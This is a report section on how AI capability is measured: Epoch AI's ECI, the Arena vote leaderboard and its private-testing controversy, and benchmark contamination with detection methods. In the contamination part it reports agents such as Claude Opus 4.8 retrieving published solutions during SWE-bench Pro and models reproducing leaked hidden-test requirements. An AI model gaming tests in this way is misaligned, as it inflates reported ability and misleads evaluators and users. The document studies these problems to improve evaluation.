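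The first check was whether one ability estimate per model could reproduce the scores. On average, it accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% on those with more than 25. The fit is good for such a simple method, but the check is partly circular because the ability estimates came from the same scores.

A harder test compared the combined ability estimates with METR's task lengths. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of task length on about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. Six of those benchmarks did better than the ability estimates, but each had results for at most 13 models, about half as many as the ability estimates could use.

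The researchers also repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. With all the benchmarks included, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, or about 13 ECI points. In 95 of the 100 repetitions, the estimate was between roughly 10 and 15 points a year. The estimated pace therefore does not depend on one or two particular benchmarks. However, random selection keeps about the same mix of subjects, so the repetitions do not test how a different mix would change the estimate.

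The researchers also looked for signs that companies tune their models to well-known benchmarks. They compared nine benchmarks that at least one of eight big developers had reported with ten that none of them had reported. Models scored about 3 ECI points higher on the reported ones, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size. With so few benchmarks on each side, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

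### What a point means

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not increase linearly with the index. For example, when the index launched, a 5-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task length.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes that equal steps on the ECI scale are equal in any meaningful sense. IQ has the same problem. The step from 85 to 100 is "equal" to the step from 130 to 145 because IQ's designers chose a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, not because they discovered something about minds. In the ECI, the choice of an S-shaped curve makes the steps "equal".

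Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark and another from 80% to 90%. On the ECI's S-shaped curve, the second gain in ability is exactly twice the first, because the second model's odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of 2.25 (from 4 to 9), which is the square of the first model's factor of 1.5. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two gains would be the same size. When Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, the S-curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%, and they predicted left-out scores about equally well. The benchmark data are therefore not enough to determine whether the second model's gain was twice as large as the first's.

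Lewis concedes that a different curve would leave the overall picture much the same. His more serious objection is that the ECI assumes every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, only shifted or stretched. Without this assumption, the scores rank the models but don't measure the gaps between them. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* defends the index, arguing that it is more likely than METR's measure to be linear if AI progress is, because it uses far more data, and more varied data. More data make the estimates less noisy but cannot show which curve gives the right units.

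The jumps between OpenAI's flagship models show why the units matter. Ho and colleagues put an early GPT-3 model at 1.0 on their original scale, GPT-4 at 1.6 and GPT-5 at 2.6, so the second jump was more than one and a half times the first. Yet many people thought GPT-5 was the smaller advance. The researchers suggest that the releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, and that sparse data make the GPT-3 estimate unreliable. Using a different curve could also change the ratio between the jumps, and benchmark results could not show that this curve was wrong.

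Some comparisons avoid the problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. Kimi K2 Thinking, a later Moonshot model, scored 145.1 in November 2025. The first model with a higher score was OpenAI's o3, released that April with 146.8. By this measure, Moonshot was nearly seven months behind, and the lag would be the same on any scale that kept the models in order. The scores are still uncertain, and the two models' intervals overlap. Even so, a lag in months is more useful than a gap in ECI points to an official who wants to know how far one country trails another.

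It also helps to translate an ECI value into expected scores on particular benchmarks, as Epoch AI does for GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. These expected scores are averages, and individual models can score far above or below them. Falcon-180B and the specialised programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B both had an ECI of about 114, but Falcon-180B scored 54% on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 84%.

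### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's researchers estimate that the top ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024. They took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that had the highest ECI when they were released, and fitted a line with one bend to their scores. The line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards.

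The date is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled data, 90% of the dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and the later pace was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. The bent line scored better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the statistical criterion. The researchers did not compare it with a smooth curve, so the data may show a gradual acceleration instead of a sudden one.

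Ho and colleagues had found that progress similarly sped up in April 2024, by a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of two they had set for an alarm. They also tested their method for false alarms by running it on artificial data in which progress never sped up. It reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, so they recommend it as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof.

The timing of the bend fits the arrival of "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering and are a plausible cause. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and developers were also putting more effort into reinforcement learning. But Lewis points out that many new benchmarks appeared around the same time, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of these models, so the bend could come partly from the tests.

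Suppose models have only two skills. Reasoning improves by 14 points every year and factual recall by 2. An index that weights them equally rises by 8 points a year. If new tests then shift all the weight to reasoning, the index rises by 14 points a year, although neither skill is improving faster than before.

As evidence, Lewis notes that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. A shift in what the index measures could produce this pattern, but so could tests with a narrower range of difficulty. Lewis considers the evidence far from conclusive. METR's data also show an acceleration in 2024 and may have the same weakness. METR's suite combines short, simple software tasks with longer, multi-step ones, and models moved from the first group to the second at about the time the acceleration began.

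Epoch AI examined the question again in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), using four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based only on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted results over the next six months. Progress had accelerated on the first three measures. A separate straight line for reasoning models described the trend best. That line began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well.

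On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. This result is expected under Lewis's explanation, because the tasks stayed the same while the models changed. However, the data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so a bend would be hard to detect. The test also gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained their models much for these conditions. Epoch AI thinks this may explain why progress on WeirdML did not speed up.

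The three measures that agree are not independent, because the ECI and the mathematics index share several benchmarks, and all three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. The shape of the trend in METR's data is also uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves that matched the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

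The evidence that progress sped up in mathematics and programming is fairly strong, but the evidence that AI ability in general began to grow twice as fast is much weaker, because it depends on the choice of benchmarks and on assuming that every ECI point represents the same gain in ability. Testing models from before and after 2024 on one large, varied set of tasks would be a better check than adding more recent benchmarks to the index.

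### Versions for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for particular fields. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimate each model's ability from the benchmarks in one field. A model needs results on at least two of those benchmarks. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well elsewhere.

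The order of models can change as a result. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, xAI's Grok 4 had a higher general ECI than GPT-5 mini (145.9 against 144.1), but GPT-5 mini did better on both mathematics tests, with 87% against 84% on OTIS Mock AIME and 20% against 12% on FrontierMath. An index fitted to these two tests alone would put GPT-5 mini first. Ho and colleagues found similar differences between companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

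The anchors limit what these versions can show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 in every field, so GPT-5 can never appear better at mathematics than at programming. If it is unusually good at mathematics, other models will look weaker in that field than they otherwise would. Epoch AI also warns against using the versions to compare long-term progress between fields, because the shared anchors make mathematics and software appear to advance at about the same pace as the general index, regardless of their actual pace.

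The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and refitted the whole scale to estimate a Cyber ECI for each model. Some models have enough results for a Cyber ECI but too few for a general one. One is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose wider release Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability.

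## Rankings by user votes: the Arena leaderboard

The AA Index and the ECI both combine benchmark results, whereas the website Arena ranks AI models by user votes. Visitors type whatever they like, compare the answers of two models and vote for the one they prefer, so there are no fixed questions and no answer key. Researchers from several universities, including the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026.

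### From votes to a rating

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote on Arena works. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can send as many further messages as they like before picking a winner, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't sway the result.

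A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena at first used Elo ratings, a method from chess, and updated them after every vote. In December 2023 it moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*β*A − *β*B)))

Each *β* is a model's strength, and Arena chooses the values that make the recorded votes most likely. The curve has the same S-shape as in the ECI, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one used in chess, where the formula becomes 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) for a lead of *d* points.

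| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

If ties count as half a win for each side, a model with a 50-point lead over a rival gets about 57 of every 100 votes between the two.

The formula can also estimate how two models would fare against each other when users have never compared them directly. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B does equally well against C, multiplying the odds gives A odds of 2.25 to 1 against C, or a 69% chance of winning a vote. This only works if both sets of votes are on similar kinds of prompts. If A beats B mostly on programming questions and B beats C mostly on poems, the 69% could be badly wrong.

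Arena reports an uncertainty interval with each score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena uses these intervals to rank models, giving each a rank of one plus the number of models that are clearly better. Several models can therefore share first place even though their scores differ.

### Style, length and what visitors ask

People tend to like long, neatly formatted answers, so Arena offers a version of the ranking with "style control", which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 57% of the time. A model that always wrote more would lead an equally good rival by about 50 points in the uncorrected ranking. Style control attributes that lead to length and rates the two models the same.

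Style control is an imperfect correction because length and quality are hard to separate. An answer may be longer because it covers a case the other one missed. The correction also has no term for flattery or a confident tone.

Even with a perfect correction, the leaderboard would still measure which answer visitors preferred in a short chat. Nobody checks whether visitors can tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. When Singh and colleagues wrote, prompts were limited to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words, which ruled out many long documents. Visitors were also disproportionately software developers, and one released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

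The mix of questions also changes. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian could therefore gain points without being changed, but only if users are still voting on it. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common halfway through. Retiring one model at the halfway point changed the final order of the four, because its old results no longer reflected the mix of tasks.

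### Picking the best of many versions

Several of the researchers who worked on the audit by Singh and colleagues were employed by Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. The audit began with their complaint that one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in fewer votes than closed models. When they asked the organisers about it in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several unreleased versions of a model.

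"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To identify models that developers were testing privately, the researchers collected 5,800 matchups from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google, and found none from academic laboratories. Individual attributions are uncertain because models can be wrong about their own origin. Meta was also preparing to release its Llama 4 models during this period, so its count may be higher than usual.

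Private testing raises scores if a developer can test many versions and publish only the best result. Every score contains some luck, and the highest of several scores probably had good luck. Suppose all the versions are equally good and the error in each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points:

| Versions tested | Expected best score above the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
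| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

An error of 10 points is realistic for a newly tested model. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with an interval of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary statistical noise, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from it.

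The two sides disagree widely on the size of the effect. The paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. To produce those gains, the versions' scores would need standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than the noise in the votes. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Luck alone could produce a gain of about that size. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal versions should score about 14 points too high.

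Real versions also differ in quality. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined standard deviation is about 14, and the highest-scoring of 27 versions should score 28 points above the average one. Half of that lead is luck, which disappears as new votes come in, and the rest is a real difference in quality. Arena considers finding this real difference a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the version that Arena's visitors like best may not be the best one for other work. A rival that tests only one version can't select among several, so it could have better models on average and still rank lower.

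Singh and colleagues also tried this with two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had done about equally well in Cohere's own tests. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. The intervals are wide enough that luck may explain much of this gap too.

### Who gets the votes and the questions

Developers also get data from Arena, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every question visitors ask that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weights models together received 29.7%. A model from either company took part in up to 34% of the votes on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for the small developer Reka.

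In its reply, Arena disputed an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The lower figure counts only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weights models in the published paper brings the total to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. According to its current rules, the formula reweights the votes so that uneven sampling does not bias the scores, but reweighting does not change how much extra data developers get from popular models.

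To test how much such data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with an OpenAI model as judge. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had not made the model more knowledgeable.

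Arena objected that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from comparing many different models. It doesn't show that a model trained on this kind of question would gain as much when real visitors vote. The experiment is good evidence that developers can tune a model to Arena's questions, but weaker evidence of how many Arena points this would add.

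### Llama 4 and the new rules

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score that put one of the models, Maverick, in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd. Luck in the votes could not plausibly account for a drop of 30 places, so most of the difference must have come from the tuning. Critics also suspected Meta of training on benchmark questions. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, notes that Meta disputed the accusations.

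Arena changed its policies after the episode and has since made its rules stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, lets developers publish a score shortly before release only if they confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Any model that began as an anonymous test carries a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. In 2025, Arena had planned this label only for developers that tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Arena now also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in votes, at a time when the official list named 47.

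The new votes should remove the part of a best-of-27 score that came from luck, but not the advantage of having 27 versions to choose from. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit developers to, for example, three versions at a time. Arena still lets developers test several versions, shows the results only to them and allows them to withdraw a model before testing is complete. The leaderboard doesn't show whether a model was its developer's only attempt or the best of dozens.

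### Arena as a business

Arena began as an academic project with corporate sponsors. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced its method, acknowledges support from Google, Microsoft and others. The project became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million a month later at a valuation of $600 million, according to Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)*. In January 2026, the company announced another $150 million from investors led by Felicis and the University of California's investment office. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million round in October that valued the company at $3.1 billion, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports.

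Arena makes its money from paid evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put annualised revenue from this service at $100 million in June, up from a total of $30 million in January. Like Artificial Analysis, Arena therefore has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the industry it ranks. It publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the private tests. Besides preference votes, it now measures factual accuracy and multi-step work, and in October it added an "Alignment Index" of how AI departs from human values in use.

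### The gap between the United States and China

Stanford HAI uses Arena scores to compare countries. In March 2026, the top-scoring American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points with style control on. The top-scoring Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI expressed the 39-point difference as 2.7% and concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed".

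The zero point is arbitrary, as with the ECI, so the 2.7% figure has no real meaning. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the same gap would be 8.4%, but expected win rates would not change. The Next Web (2026) compared the 2.7% with benchmark gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, which are in different units. Win rates allow a fairer comparison. Fortune (2026) put GPT-4 above 1,300 in May 2023 and the best Chinese model below 1,000. With that lead of over 300 points, GPT-4 would have won at least 85% of the votes, compared with about 56% for Claude Opus 4.6 with its 2.7% lead.

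The gap in Arena visitors' preferences did shrink a great deal, but it is less clear whether the gap on difficult work shrank as much. Suppose four out of five questions are so easy that visitors like both models' answers equally. To win 56% of the votes overall, the stronger model would then have to win about 78% on the remaining fifth, a lead of around 220 points. An official interested in advanced research or hacking would care mainly about that fifth. Stanford HAI itself cites the audit by Singh and colleagues and warns that Arena scores may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

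### Betting on first place

Traders use the leaderboard to settle bets. In November 2024, the prediction exchange Kalshi notified the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission of a contract on the "difference in capability" between the best OpenAI and Google models, measured in Elo points. Kalshi also filed a contract on whether a Chinese company's model would outrank those of Google, Anthropic or OpenAI.

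The settlement rules have to produce a single winner even when several models share the top rank on Arena. Under Kalshi's terms for one contract, the model with the best rank wins, and ties are broken by highest score, then number of votes, then earlier release date. Traders can therefore win or lose money on a score difference too small to affect Arena's ranks.

The contracts don't all use the same ranking. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes a 2025 contract that used the default scores, with style control on, and broke ties by alphabetical order of company name. Robinhood's *Best AI this week*, from August 2026, used the scores with style control removed. If one company led with style control and another led without it, both could be "the best AI" on the same day.

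Such contracts also give outsiders a reason to interfere with the votes. Singh and colleagues did not investigate vote rigging, but they cite experiments in which attackers identified the anonymous models from their answers and voted for a favourite at low cost. Arena limits the votes from each internet address and screens for bots and suspicious voting. These defences matter most when the leading models are a few points apart, because a small number of false votes could then change which model ranks first.

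## Leaked test questions and tuning to the test

Most benchmarks keep the same questions for years, whereas visitors to Arena type new ones every day. Copies of the fixed questions can end up in the text a model is trained on, and the model may then score well because it has memorized the answers. This problem, called contamination, is one of several ways a score can overstate ability.

### How scores become inflated

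Benchmark authors usually publish their questions online, where AI companies collect training text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other ways that questions can enter training data, such as blog posts that discuss the solutions and collections of practice questions for later training. Leaks can be accidental. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish it. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data. The developers had reported a ZebraLogic score and have since fixed the error.

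A model can also learn from a reworded version of a test question. Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of 76% of the competition problems in the CodeForces benchmark and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds, because any large collection of code will contain functions for tasks as basic as flattening a nested list.

To measure the effect, the researchers took half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, and trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen. When they mixed the reworded questions into other data at a realistic rate of 4 in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles did not improve, which suggests that the model had learned MuSR's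 format more than reasoning in general. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

These results make it hard to separate cheating from practice. When developers write training tasks modelled on a benchmark, or have an AI model generate them, the model trained on those tasks can learn the habits of the test as well as the subject, as a student does from past exam papers. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 such tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to look for copies and close paraphrases. A check like this can show that the training tasks do not repeat the test, but not how much of the improvement carries over to other work.

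One way to check whether leaked questions or tuning to the test have raised a model's score is to change the test slightly. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder. The comparison can't rule this out because it included no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals.

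Agents with internet access can find the answers during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the coding-tool company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from past changes to real software. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the published solution. When Cursor restricted internet access and removed the software's version history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved solutions had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, so the model could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the solutions. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

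Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found a smaller effect when they tested research agents on medical benchmarks. They estimated that leaked answers raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest increase on a set of expert-level biology and chemistry questions.

### How to detect a leak

The oldest way to detect leaked test questions is to search for long runs of identical words in the test and the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. Outsiders can rarely do this because most companies keep their training data secret. The method also misses reworded questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' published filters on the equivalent questions they had found, no filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

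Likelihood tests for leaked questions don't require access to the training data. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on, so an unusually high probability for a test question suggests a leak. But a question may also get a high probability because its wording is common, and later training can hide the signal.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained a model on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, then tested whether ten detection methods could tell the halves apart. They measured how often each method rated a randomly chosen seen question more suspicious than an unseen one, so guessing would score 50%. Several simple likelihood tests reached about 73%. After brief reinforcement learning on other questions, detection became less accurate, but the contaminated model still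 scored 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a clean model with the same later training. When the researchers instead contaminated models that had already learned to reason at length, most methods did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions, much as Olmo 3 had improved on the unseen half of MuSR.

Reciting the test is much stronger evidence of a leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes giving four pretrained models a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers. It recited 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and reproduced the typo "examble". DeepSeek's model recited 9%. Reciting a whole question and its answer is hard to explain without a leak, but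 a model that recites nothing may still have learned from the test. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no existing method is reliable for every type of contamination and stage of training.

Researchers can also write a new version of an old test and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from AI, and 1,205 remained after the researchers checked the answers and how well the problems matched the originals. The researchers matched the new test, GSM1k, to GSM8K on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes,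 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so GSM1k was probably no harder.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on the original test, GSM8k. The leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop, perhaps because they could solve such easy problems whether or not they had seen them. Even contaminated models had real ability: Microsoft's small Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved over half the new problems. Writing a new test is expensive, and it can fail to detect tuning to a type of question, because the new questions are deliberately similar to the old ones.

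### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets a bug report and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI had engineers select the problems in 2024, and the benchmark became a standard part of model announcements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it.

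First, many of the tests were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a specific function name that was not in the bug report. A model without inside knowledge that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

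Second, models had been trained on some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them referred to a later version of the software, which contained a feature that the tests required but the task description left out. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for knowledge of the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. This search was designed to find the clearest cases, so it doesn't show how much leaks raised the scores. If leaks explain all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising successes, they added 6.2 points to its score.

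The two problems made each other worse. Near the top of the scale, a model could gain more points mainly by knowing what the faulty tests required.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating from an audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Models could still score above 70%, partly because some of the broken tests accepted incomplete solutions. Cursor's results suggest that models also raised their scores by looking up answers.

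### Do leaks change the ranking?

If every model gains equally from a leak, their ranking stays the same. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when leaks gave some models an advantage of about 16 points on the affected questions. Among the real models, 95% of the estimated advantages were below 3.5 points.

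Their method works well for memorised wording. It flagged most of the models that researchers had deliberately trained on the original test questions, and none of those trained on legitimate practice material. As expected, it missed models trained on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng caught these models when they used newly written questions, and the rankings of the public models still had a correlation of 0.972. New questions would not necessarily reveal the kind of tuning that raised Olmo 3's score on all of MuSR. Also, most of the 47 models date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models and agents that look up answers.

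Leaks seem to be less evenly spread among newer models. On the standard version of SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.0%. With Cursor's restrictions, GPT-5.4 led 75.2% to 71.6%.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a more dramatic reversal. ERNIE had the highest average of the four pretrained models on 20 benchmarks, at 85.2%. Marking every recited question wrong reduced its average to 68.6%, the lowest of the four, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. This correction is a worst case, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. The published figures make it possible to work out ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it did not recite:

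| Benchmark | Questions recited | Original score | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the other questions. It may have memorised some of those without reciting them, or it may be good at this kind of question. If it could have solved the recited GSM8K problems at the same 86% rate, the leak added about 5 points to that score rather than 74. The recitations prove that ERNIE saw the tests, but it may not be the weakest of the four models.

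### From one test to an index

In a weighted average, an error in one test's score affects the total in proportion to that test's weight. If leaked questions add 20 points to a model's score on a test that counts for 10% of the AA Index, the model's total rises by 2 points. That would move a model from 49 to 51, over a threshold of 50.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up a tenth of the AA Index, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found signs that its hidden tests had leaked. Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned requirements that appeared only in those tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for that task, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked. If the model would otherwise have failed all nine tasks, the leak added about 14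 points to its Terminal-Bench score and 1.4 to its AA Index. An AI judge identified the nine cases, so a few may be lucky guesses.

In the ECI, the effect of a leak depends on the benchmark's slope and on the model's other results. Suppose a model's true score is 50% on every benchmark, each with a slope of 0.1, and a leak raises one score to 70%. An estimate based on that score alone would put the model's ability about 8.5 points too high. With four results, the minimum for the index, the average score is 55% and the estimate is 2 points too high. With 20 results, the average is 51% and the error is only 0.4 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 2-point error equals about seven weeks of progress, and the 0.4-point error equals about ten days.

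A steeper slope for the contaminated benchmark affects the error in two opposite ways. The same 20-point rise implies a smaller gain in ability, but the fit also gives the benchmark more influence. If its slope is 0.2 and the other three stay at 0.1, the error grows from 2 points to about 2.3. If its slope is 0.05, the error shrinks to about 1.2. These figures assume that scores on all four benchmarks scatter equally around their curves.

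If every model benefits from the same leak, all the totals in a weighted average rise, and more models cross a fixed threshold. The ECI's fit would instead mostly lower the test's estimated difficulty and leave the models' estimated abilities almost unchanged. If only newer models benefit, part of the gain from the leak can show up in the ECI as progress.

### Private and rotating tests

Keeping the questions secret is the most obvious defence. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it works, as the College Board does for the SAT, an American university admission test.

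Test questions are harder to keep secret from AI models than from students. Most closed models run on their developers' servers, so every test sends the questions to the company with the most to gain from seeing them. Ishida Lab's *CapBencher* points out that scores also leak information. A developer that submits a hundred versions of a model and keeps the changes that raise its score can tune the model to a test without reading the questions. This resembles the selection among private versions on Arena, and the simplest remedy is to limit submissions.

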